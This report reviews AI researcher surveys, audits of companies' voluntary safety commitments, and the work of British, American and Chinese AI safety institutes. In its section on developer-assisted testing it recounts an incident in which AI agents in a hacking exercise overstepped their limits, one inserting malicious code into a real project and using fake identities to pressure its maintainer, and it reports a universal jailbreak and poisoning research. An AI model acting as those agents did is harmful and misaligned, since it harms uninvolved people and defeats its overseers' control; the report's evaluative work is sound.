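A team at University College London (UCL) surveyed AI researchers in June and July 2024 and received 4,260 replies. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) first reported the results. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed the same replies, so the two publications count as one piece of evidence.

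The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. About 11% mentioned malicious use, 4% alignment and control, and 3% existential risk. Grace and colleagues seem to have found far more concern. Depending on the question, 38% to 51% of their respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction.

Both results can be right, since a researcher might see a 10% chance of catastrophe and still worry most about fraud, which is already happening. O'Donovan and colleagues reasonably object that asking for probabilities hides how uncertain and varied researchers' views are. But asking researchers for only their biggest worry leaves out their other concerns, so the 3% figure is poor evidence that they consider alignment funding unimportant.

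### What should be open?

Most respondents to the UCL survey agreed that advanced AI models should be open-source. The team deliberately left "open-source" undefined, so some respondents may have been thinking of open weights and others of fully open models.

Only one in four respondents thought companies should be free to train on any publicly available text or images. Restrictions on training data can also limit what developers release. For example, a developer with a novelist's permission to train on a book but not to republish it could release the model's weights but not all of its data. Many researchers may therefore favour open models in principle while supporting copyright rules that would make fully open ones harder to produce.

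Surveys on peer review show that support for openness can depend on what is disclosed. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) found support for openness among machine-learning researchers, most of them involved in one large conference. It also describes a 2017 survey across many disciplines, in which about 60% favoured some openness in peer review but respondents strongly disliked revealing reviewers' identities. Support may similarly fall when researchers have to share a model that took them years to build.

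### Academics and company staff

About 77% of the UCL respondents worked in universities or research organisations. If 65% of them had agreed that models should be open-source and everyone else had disagreed, a bare majority of all respondents would still have agreed. The overall result is therefore weak evidence of what company staff think.

Where O'Donovan and colleagues compare academic and industry researchers, the differences are mostly small. For example, 47% of academics and 43% of industry researchers thought companies should need a creator's explicit permission to train on their work, a difference that was not statistically significant. Industry researchers were more likely to name hype as their main worry (7% versus 4%) and to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks.

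Every participant from a leading AI company interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) had considered the possibility that AI systems will automate AI research, and reported regular discussions of it at work. Academics had often given it little thought, and one PhD student doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all.

Company staff may take the idea more seriously than professors because they see stronger models earlier, or because colleagues and employers encourage it. Either way, the gap could affect grants. Peer review protects researchers from politicians' preferences, but it still leaves them exposed to their own profession's blind spots. For example, professors reviewing a proposal on the risks of automated AI research may reject it as far-fetched when company researchers would consider it urgent.

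Small surveys cannot precisely measure differences of opinion between groups. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) covered 111 people, divided into safety researchers, academics and industry professionals. With 37 people in each group, a difference between two groups would have to exceed about 23 percentage points before chance became an unlikely explanation.

### Do countries differ?

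In all three surveys that Grace and colleagues compare, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected machines to outperform humans at every task sooner than respondents with degrees from North America did. This is weak evidence about national research systems, because respondents may no longer work where they studied and their forecasts don't show what they think about publication. The 2026 interview study includes second-hand remarks about scepticism among Chinese researchers, but its author considers the international evidence limited.

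The UCL data are a better starting point because the team asked where people worked. About 300 respondents worked in China and 940 in the United States, enough to detect a difference of roughly 7 percentage points on a yes-or-no question. O'Donovan and colleagues compared respondents' main worries by gender, employer and several attitudes, but not by country. They did find no substantial differences between researchers in Britain and the rest on any major issue.

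China is underrepresented in the sample. It accounts for 8% of the respondents who named a country, but nearly 36% of the world's AI papers in 2025 by Hung's count. The survey's worldwide averages therefore mostly reflect opinion outside China.

### Whom do researchers trust?

Two-thirds of the UCL respondents would hold the creators of AI systems to account for the systems' effects in the world. Similar shares in universities, companies and the public sector thought computer scientists were best placed to understand the risks. According to the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, researchers wanted to involve the public later in AI development rather than earlier.

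This confidence in their own profession leaves open which institution should employ computer scientists, since they work in companies and state laboratories as well as universities.

O'Donovan and colleagues cite a Pew Research Center survey in which 1,013 AI experts, like the public, wanted more regulation. But in the 2023 survey, 73% of respondents thought the possibility of authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations deserved substantial or extreme concern.

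### Who does not answer

The newer surveys have more respondents, but a smaller share of the people contacted took part.

| Survey | Date | Replies | Share of those contacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 524 | 20% |
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 | 15% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues | June–July 2024 | 4,260 | 4% |

The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. It analysed replies from 4.3% of the people it invited.

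With such low response rates, respondents' views could differ substantially from those of everyone contacted. If 70% of the 15% who answered in 2023 wanted more priority for safety research, but fewer than about 46% of the others did, only a minority of everyone contacted would hold that view. With a 4% response rate, a two-thirds majority among respondents could be a minority of everyone contacted if support among the others were just under half.

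Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the 2023 survey. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, she suggested that junior people were more likely to reply because they had less email to answer. Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to how likely respondents thought an extremely bad outcome was, which partly answers her concern. They also offered $50 for taking part and kept the invitation vague, so that it would not especially attract people with strong views on AI risk. Their checks found no large response bias, though these can't show what people who never replied thought.

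All three teams found people through their publications, which is a more serious problem for questions about openness. A scientist whose employer forbids publication would probably never receive an invitation. The surveys therefore leave out many people who work under the strictest secrecy and probably overstate support for openness in the field as a whole. The UCL team reduced this bias somewhat by using an online archive popular with company researchers, but a company can keep its most sensitive work out of that archive too.

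### Language and political caution

The UCL survey was available only in English. This avoided translation errors but probably favoured people who had studied or worked abroad, whose views may differ from those of their colleagues at home. In a Chinese version, a respondent might support more "safety research" with cyberattacks in mind, because the Chinese term for AI safety can also mean AI security. A common check on translations is to have a second translator put the questions back into English without seeing the original.

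Political caution is hard to detect in survey replies. A researcher at a Chinese state laboratory may hesitate to criticise government control of publication, even in an anonymous survey. An American who depends on federal grants could be similarly hesitant, and a company employee may avoid criticising the company. Nobody knows how much such caution affected the replies.

Researchers can ask sensitive questions indirectly with a list experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, see four harmless statements and report only how many they agree with. The other half see the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "Officials have too much control over what laboratories publish." If the two groups agree with an average of 1.8 and 2.1 statements, about 30% agree with the sensitive statement, but no individual has admitted it. The method needs a large sample. With about 300 UCL respondents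 in China, the estimate could easily be wrong by more than 20 percentage points.

### Opinions and decisions

Most respondents to the 2023 survey wanted society to give safety research more priority, yet safety accounts for only 4.5% of American AI papers in ETO's count. Both can be true because someone who works on computer vision can sincerely want other people to do more safety research. Their support adds to the research only if somebody changes jobs, topics or budgets.

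Researchers also have limited control over releases. A company scientist may favour open weights but have no say in whether the company publishes them. Surveys of employees therefore cannot show whether developers keep their promises, which audits would have to check. Similarly, researchers may support reviewing research before publication without carrying out the reviews, though conferences can narrow that gap by requiring authors to discuss possible harms.

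### A survey that would compare research systems

None of these surveys directly compares national research systems. A survey designed to do so would sample academics and company staff separately in each country, ideally from staff lists so that people who rarely publish could take part. Detecting a 10-point difference between two groups reliably takes about 390 replies from each. Two groups in each of seven countries would require nearly 5,500 replies, or about 36,000 invitations at the 2023 response rate and 127,000 at UCL's. Switzerland and Singapore may not have enough company researchers, so results there might have to be less precise.

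The questions should present specific choices. *Expert Survey* (2025) asked researchers to rate 105 areas of AI reliability and security research by importance and tractability, which is a better model for funding questions than asking whether safety deserves "more". For publication, the team could describe a laboratory that has found a cheap way to remove a popular open-weight model's safeguards, and ask respondents whether it should publish the method, warn developers privately first, or keep it secret.

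The team could also randomly assign respondents to read that a ministry, a research council or a company had funded the work. A large difference between the groups' answers would suggest that the funder affects what researchers consider acceptable, even within one country.

Finally, respondents should say whether they published their most recent safety result, how long that took and who decided. Some would refuse to answer or misremember, but the replies would give a first estimate of how much safety research goes unpublished in each system.

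## Audits of voluntary safety commitments

Outsiders can check whether companies keep their promises by comparing each promise with the public record. Several research groups have done this since 2023. They rarely see a company's internal records, so their audits mostly test what the company has published about its own conduct.

### Turning a promise into a score

In 2023 the White House persuaded 15 AI companies to make eight commitments, including testing models before release and protecting model weights from theft. Apple joined in 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies.

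The commitments were too vague to check directly, so the researchers split them into 30 yes-or-no items that kept the original wording. The commitment on societal risks, for example, became four items: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children. These items were still vague, so the researchers also defined what counted as a pass. A company passed the first item if it named a trust and safety team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to act.

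Two researchers independently scored every company on every item, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores (76%). Two people guessing would agree about half the time, so the scores involved a good deal of judgement. The whole team settled the disputed scores by discussion.

A zero means the team found no adequate public evidence, although only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything. A company that has excellent security but discloses nothing about it gets the same zero as a company with no security. The team also scored some items generously. Meta passed the item on protecting children because it works with child-safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies that make no audio or images automatically passed the items on watermarking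 them, which helped make watermarking the highest-scoring commitment.

The companies' average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights. The paper gives the average for that commitment as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another. The higher figure is impossible because eleven of the 16 companies failed all three items and none of the other five passed all three, so there were at most 10 passes out of 48, or 21%.

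The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, had the six highest scores. They averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Early signatories also scored higher, but six of the seven companies that signed first belong to the forum. The seventh, Inflection, scored 37%, much like the later signatories, so signing early probably did little by itself. Wang and colleagues suspect that the first signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. Their audit has no earlier scores to show whether any company changed.

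### The Seoul and Industry Alliance commitments

Two later sets of promises allow a more direct comparison between China and other countries. Britain and South Korea organised the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. More had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). China's AI Industry Alliance launched its AI Safety Commitments in December 2024, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025).

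| | Seoul | Industry Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Organiser | British and South Korean governments | Industry body that works closely with CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry |
| Signatories | 16 companies at first, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) | 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Zhipu |
| Main promises | Publish a framework for managing severe risks; set up accountable governance; hold back a model if its risks cannot be sufficiently reduced | Fund safety teams; test models; protect data; secure software and hardware; allow outside oversight; research frontier safety |
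| Legal penalty for breaking them | None | None |

Elmgren, Singer and Guest (2025), in *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, say that the Chinese commitments closely mirror the Seoul ones. Concordia AI also sees similarities, but notes that the Seoul commitments put more emphasis on defining the point at which a risk becomes critical. At Seoul, companies agreed that some test results should stop a release, but a company that funded a safety team and tested every model would keep most of the Chinese commitments even if it released them all regardless of the results.

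CAICT asked signatories of the Chinese commitments to send it details by 15 March 2025, including how they had organised their safety teams and which datasets they used for testing. It planned to compile the best practices for the rest of the industry. A company could provide all these details without publishing anything, and would then get no credit in an audit of public documents.

Governments were closely involved in both agreements, so comparing them does not separate the effects of state coordination from those of companies' free choice. The agreements differ mainly in whether companies report to the public or to an official body.

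### Who published a safety framework?

In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues reported that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. They described compliance elsewhere as patchy. They also noted that DeepSeek was missing from a second round of the Chinese commitments, which China's new AI safety association had announced that summer.

A reader's comment below the article called it "highly misleading". According to the comment, the second round was only a plan for future work, and DeepSeek and other large companies had disclosed in July 2025 how they had carried out the original Industry Alliance commitments. The comment is weak evidence, and it does not contradict the main finding, because DeepSeek never signed at Seoul and a company can meet one set of commitments without meeting another.

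The *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) was the next check, published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology. By then Z.ai, the only Chinese signatory of the Seoul commitments in the index, still had no published framework. The French company Mistral had also signed and had not published one either, so the failure is not limited to Chinese companies.

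The promise to publish a framework is one of the easiest to audit. An auditor can ask whether the developer signed the commitment, published its framework and follows it, and whether the framework is any good.

The American company Anthropic signed the commitments and published a safety framework. It told the institute that most of the framework's measures were fully in operation. The institute's reviewers gave it a B− for safety frameworks, the best grade of any company, but criticised it for weakening a promise to pause development unilaterally. The new version commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. An audit item that checks only whether a company has published a framework would not detect this change.

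For Z.ai, the audit stops at the second question. Reviewers gave it a D−, with a little credit for having a dedicated safety team.

The state-backed example is the Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi that signed at Seoul, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit*. None of the three audits in this section scored it, so the evidence covers only the first question. Shanghai AI Lab, which is also state-backed, is a partial substitute. It did not sign at Seoul, but in July 2025 it voluntarily published a detailed framework with Concordia AI, along with test results for Chinese and foreign models. A private Chinese signatory had promised to publish a framework but failed to do so.

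Companies' own accounts of whether they follow their frameworks are a poor guide to quality. Meta told the institute that its framework was substantially in operation, and OpenAI said its own was still in progress, but reviewers gave Meta a C− and OpenAI a C+.

Voluntary frameworks are also becoming harder to distinguish from legal ones. Bengio and colleagues noted in early 2026 that a few jurisdictions were starting to make such practices legal requirements. The institute found that five companies had published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached. Some of the recent improvement may therefore reflect new laws more than stronger norms.

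### Grades for nine companies

The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six areas. Staff collected public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and sent each company a survey, which five completed. Seven outside experts then graded the areas they knew best. They could weight the indicators within an area as they saw fit, and the institute averaged their grades.

| Company | Home country | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
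|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | United States | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | United States (parent company) | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | United States | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai | China | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | United States | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | China | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | France | 0.33 | F | F |

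The American companies average 1.78 and the Chinese ones 0.74. If nationality made no difference, the three Chinese companies would rank this low among the eight about 7% of the time, so chance is a possible but not very likely explanation.

Converted to numbers, the index's grades for safety frameworks average about 1.9 for the American companies and 0.5 for the Chinese ones. For current harms, which covers benchmark results, safeguards, incidents and military use, the averages are about 1.5 and 1.4. The Chinese companies are therefore far behind on published policies but almost level on this broader record of conduct. The comparison on current harms has weaknesses, since a company with more users is likely to have more incidents and lawsuits. But it is a good reason not to treat the lack of a published policy as proof that a product is dangerous.

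Some indicators also suit Western companies better. Five of the ten indicators on information sharing concern voluntary cooperation. They cover a reporting scheme run by the G7 group of rich democracies, a European code of practice, the Seoul commitments, the institute's own survey, and a 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. None covers the Industry Alliance commitments. Z.ai does best on the indicator for the superintelligence statement, because its chief executive signed it and no leader of the other eight companies did.

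The institute tried to reduce this bias by giving reviewers a summary of Chinese AI regulation. The reviewers thought the Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected that regulation rather than the companies' own safety leadership. If so, state rules raised the companies' scores in an index of mostly voluntary practice, and the gap might have been wider without those rules.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) described this retreat as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. The retreat fits the theory of AI races, in which a leader gives up caution when a rival is close behind, but it is also what we would expect if the companies had never expected to pause.

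### Why the transparency average fell

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) graded 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose about training data, computing, testing, release and use. Each question came with detailed notes on what would earn a point, and two scorers agreed 89% of the time, noticeably more often than in the White House audit.

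The average openness score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025 (40.7 before rounding down), but about half of the fall came from adding companies to the index. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI were new in 2025 and averaged 21.5. Without them, the 2025 average would have been 49.

Nine companies appeared in both years, and their scores fell by about 6 points on average. Seven of the nine declined. Mistral fell the most, by 37 points, and without it the average decline would have been about 2 points. IBM's 31-point rise offset Meta's 29-point fall.

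Even the 6-point decline is hard to interpret because the questions changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers adapted the other 36 from old ones. They deliberately made some questions harder. A company could once earn a point for loosely describing what its model could do, but now it must list the abilities it specifically trained the model to have. Mistral and Anthropic also stopped preparing their own reports, so the researchers had to search for the information themselves.

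The best evidence of a real decline comes from companies that stopped disclosing facts they had previously shared. In 2024 AI21 Labs gave the size of its training data and OpenAI named its computing supplier, but neither did so in 2025. Transparency therefore got worse in places, but the drop from 58 to 40 greatly exaggerates how much the same companies changed.

The individual answers are more useful than the average for studying release norms. Twelve of the 13 companies tested their model's abilities before release and published the results, but only four did the same for its risks. Seven described the stages of their release process, and seven disclosed the level of risk they would consider too high. Describing abilities helps sell a model, which may be why that norm has spread much further.

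### Nationality, size and business model

American companies averaged 43 on the transparency index and the two Chinese companies averaged 29. Much of this 14-point gap seems to come from differences in who their customers are. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68, probably because business customers demand more information, and three of them are American. Both Chinese companies serve consumers as well as businesses. The four American companies that do the same averaged 34, only 5 points more than the Chinese companies.

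Preparing a report made an even larger difference. The seven companies that wrote their own averaged 54, while the six whose reports the researchers wrote averaged 25. Neither Chinese company wrote its own. Among the companies that didn't, the Chinese average of 29 was slightly higher than the American average of 25. A simple comparison of national averages is therefore unreliable, though these groups of two or three companies are too small to rule out an effect of nationality.

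A company's age seems to matter little. Based on the individual scores published by Wan and colleagues, six established technology firms averaged 41 and seven start-ups averaged 40. Wan and colleagues report a wider gap, 46 to 36, but those averages do not match the individual scores.

Large developers may do better in some audits because they have staff to write usage policies and safety documents. Frontier Model Forum members did best on the White House commitments but finished in the middle of the transparency index because they disclosed little about how they built their models. OpenAI had the highest score in the White House audit, 83%, but scored only 35 out of 100 for transparency. IBM scored 53% in the White House audit and 95 for transparency. A ranking of companies, or of the countries they come from, therefore depends heavily on which promises the auditor checks.

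None of these audits can compare companies with universities. The White House and the Industry Alliance sought commitments from companies, and the UK government announced the Seoul commitments as an agreement among "global AI tech companies". There is no sign that the organisers asked any university to sign. The transparency index excludes academic and non-profit developers because their practices differ from those of businesses. Whether a university that trains and releases its own model follows these norms therefore doesn't affect any of the scores.

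## Case studies of national AI safety institutes and what they publish

Audits of companies rely mostly on what the companies publish about themselves. A government can also test the models directly through an AI safety institute, a government-backed body that tests AI systems, researches their risks or coordinates such work. Ten jurisdictions had launched one by February 2025, according to *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025). An institute that finds a serious fault in a model has to decide whom to tell, and its decision may depend on who runs the institute and how it got access to the model.

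### How the institutes are built

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government's science department and also runs the Alignment Project's grants. It started in November 2023 and describes itself as "a startup in government" with "substantial funding". By May 2024, it had more than 30 technical staff. Developers give it access to their models under voluntary agreements, as Shepparton News notes, and it can switch off some of the safety filters to see a model's full capabilities.

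UK AISI replaced "Safety" with "Security" in its name on 14 February 2025, according to a note it added to an older post. Its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* (2025) that its mission had "sharpened and accelerated" that year. The institute still publishes on alignment, although the new name suggests a retreat from it. In 2026 it published work on whether models would sabotage safety research and whether people will find AI systems harder to oversee, as well as a great deal on cyberattacks.

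The American equivalent is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency in the Commerce Department, and has had three names. The US AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, which Carvao (2025) described as a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". By December 2026 NIST was calling it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Most of its published tests carry the name CAISI.

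According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre helps industry develop voluntary standards and leads unclassified tests of AI systems for national security risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons. It also assesses rival countries' systems and looks for backdoors in them. NIST expects it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, which is awkward for a testing body because its results could one day support such regulation.

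The centre's budget is unclear. *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire* (Cummings, 2026) reports $55 million for it in the 2026 spending bill, but the headline assigns the sum to NIST, so it probably covers other AI work too. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January 2026 that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026). Its leadership has also been unstable. Chris Fall became director in April 2026 and resigned three months later (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

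The centre has nevertheless widened its access to models. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that by then the centre had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in Paris in February 2025, is a coalition of existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Laboratory and CAICT, the think tank under the industry ministry. Forming a coalition spared the government from choosing between the groups that wanted to become the national institute. CnAISDA's address and phone number are at Tsinghua. In mid-2025 it had no formal secretariat, so it probably had few if any staff of its own, and its exact relationship with the government was unclear. Singer and colleagues found that it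 mainly represented China abroad and did not test models, though several of its members did.

| | United Kingdom | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Institute inside the science department | Centre inside NIST | Coalition around Tsinghua University |
| Main work | Testing models and researching their risks | Testing models, supporting voluntary standards, assessing foreign AI | Representing China abroad, advising the government |
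| Staff and money | Over 30 technical staff in May 2024; "substantial" funding | $55 million for 2026, probably shared with other NIST work | No formal secretariat in mid-2025 |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open weights | Voluntary agreements; downloads of open weights | None of its own; some members test models |
| Changes since 2025 | "Safety" became "Security" | Two new names; more emphasis on security and foreign rivals | New in February 2025 |

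Canada, France and India also use networks of existing organisations, while a university hosts Singapore's institute. In a joint exercise in 2025, Singapore's institute led tests of whether AI agents leak sensitive information or assist with fraud, and Britain's led the cybersecurity tests. The organisers wanted to improve their methods and put little weight on the models' scores.

These designs are almost the reverse of what one might expect from how each country organises research. China steers AI research more than Britain or the United States does, yet its institute is the most loosely organised of the three. An institute's design also does not determine its priorities. China's network kept the original focus on catastrophic risks, whereas France and India announced their institutes without discussing AI systems that people might struggle to control.

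### Testing a model without its developer

Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on 16 June 2026. CAISI completed its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July and published it on 17 July. According to the assessment, CAISI staff downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and ran them on the centre's own cloud servers, so Z.ai could not have stopped the test by refusing or withdrawing access.

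The testers reproduced some of Z.ai's published scores to check that they had set up the model properly, then compared it with other leading models. The table shows scores, in per cent, for four of the nine capability benchmarks.

| Benchmark | What it tests | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turning known software flaws into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
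| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software bugs | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |

GLM-5.2 trailed OpenAI's GPT-5.5 by about 6 points on the public benchmark SWE-Bench Verified and by 36 points on PortBench, which CAISI keeps private. One possible reason is that models learn the answers to public tests during training, but the two benchmarks also involve different tasks, so this may explain only part of the difference. CAISI used the private results to challenge Z.ai's account of the model's coding ability.

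To sum up many benchmarks in one number, CAISI used a method from school testing called item response theory. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model's chance of success is:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

On the scale in CAISI's charts, a lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points ahead would solve it 10 times out of 11. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. The method assumes one kind of ability matters for every task, a strong assumption for models that are good at mathematics but much worse at hacking. CAISI partly allowed for this by calculating a separate score for cyber abilities.

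The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models. However, publicly known attacks never hijacked it when it worked as an agent.

CAISI tested the American models with the extra filters their developers add, and GLM-5.2 without any. This was reasonable, because someone who downloads GLM-5.2 gets no such filters. But Z.ai's own online service might have done better, and CAISI warned that testing it could give different results.

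Eight of the nine capability benchmarks are public, so other researchers can repeat most of that work. The tests for hijacking, malicious cyber requests and sensitive biology questions are private. CAISI described the topics of the cyber requests but withheld their wording. Developers who had the wording could train a model to refuse those 30 requests and little else.

### Testing with the developer's help

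An institute needs the developer's cooperation to test a closed model with its filters off. AISI had this cooperation in July 2026, when it gave AI agents a hacking exercise on simulated networks. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models and deliberately left the internet connection open. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents went beyond the exercise in ten runs and took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

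Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mythos 5 acted outside the exercise in 9 of its 43 runs (21%), compared with 1 of 35 (3%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. If the runs had been independent, chance would be an unlikely explanation for the difference.

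AISI openly reported its own mistakes. In some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to treat the exercise as impossible to finish within the rules. AISI had no system for monitoring the exercise live, and its general security monitoring did not flag the behaviour until 28 July, three days after it began. AISI said it planned to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. By late October it had also published an account of its security changes and an analysis of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did.

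AISI worked with Anthropic and OpenAI on the investigation and still named both companies' models, which is decent evidence that a developer's cooperation does not guarantee AISI's silence. It is weaker evidence of how AISI would treat an embarrassing result that no outsider could notice, because people on GitHub had already seen the malicious code and the story might have come out anyway.

Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer that dislikes a report can delay access to its next model or attach conditions, which gives it some power over publication even without a formal veto. The US government did not disclose the details of its 2026 agreements, so outsiders cannot tell whether a developer may comment on a draft or block it.

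AISI's test of GPT-5.5 shows another limit, because it made a flaw public without establishing whether OpenAI had fixed it. AISI's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, which bypassed the safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version, as The Decoder reported.

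Such detailed reports were less common in the institute's first two years. It tested more than 30 models in that time but shared the results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. This supports the earlier warning that an institute with few publications may be passing its findings to people who can act on them. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) noted that the trends report, published in December 2025, presented combined results. These show how fast the field is moving, but a customer cannot use them to avoid the model with the weakest safeguards.

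### Chinese tests of Chinese models

Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk framework defines red lines for intolerable risks and yellow lines for early warning. The laboratory sets them by considering where a model is used, who or what might cause harm, and which abilities would make the harm possible.

| Zone | What the developer should do |
|---|---|
| Green | Release the model as normal and keep monitoring it |
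| Yellow | Strengthen safeguards and control the release |
| Red | Suspend development or release until the risk falls |

Shanghai AI Lab (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, applied the framework to 18 models (nine American, eight Chinese and one French). No model reached the red zone in any area the laboratory rated. Every model stayed below the yellow line for cyberattacks and uncontrolled AI research, but most were in the yellow zone for persuasion because they could shift people's opinions. The laboratory could not rule out that most models belonged in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks. Newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyberattacks, persuasion and collusion between agents.

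The laboratory ran part of its evaluation on Inspect, free testing software from the British institute. CAISI also used Inspect to evaluate GLM-5.2. Common software makes it easier for researchers in one country to repeat another country's tests, but the scores are not comparable because the tasks and computing budgets differ.

In February 2026 Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) updated the Shanghai evaluation with 13 newer models, eight of them Chinese. Two of the Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.8, are closed, so the laboratory is willing to report on domestic companies' models even when the public can't download them. In one experiment, training data with only 1% to 5% flawed examples made a model dishonest in unrelated areas. The researchers also tested a way to make models harder to manipulate, which reduced shifts in the models' opinions by up to 62%.

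Evaluations like these go out of date quickly. The February update found that models failed hacking challenges that needed long-term planning. Five months later, the Chinese model Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The simulation had no active defenders, so a real network could be much harder to attack.

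Companies register for CAICT's tests, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay away, which Z.ai could not do when CAISI tested GLM-5.2. Suppose 20 developers have one model each, and 10 of the models would pass. If nine of those 10 are registered, along with two of the others, nine of the 11 tested models (82%) will pass, even though only half of all the models would.

Passing also means different things in different tests. Singer and colleagues found that tests by CAICT and other members of the Chinese association ranged from checking for content that might harm China's image to checking whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals. They described the quality and nature of these tests as sometimes unclear.

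Other Chinese bodies publish their own work, so there is no single national assessment of a model. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance's own set of risk tests. In November 2026 staff at Concordia AI and Z.ai published a joint risk framework for open-weight models, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026).

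### The American pause

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that directed agencies to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The director also decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

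A week after the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration implemented the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* described a fight inside the White House over who should review the most powerful models and how much the public should see.

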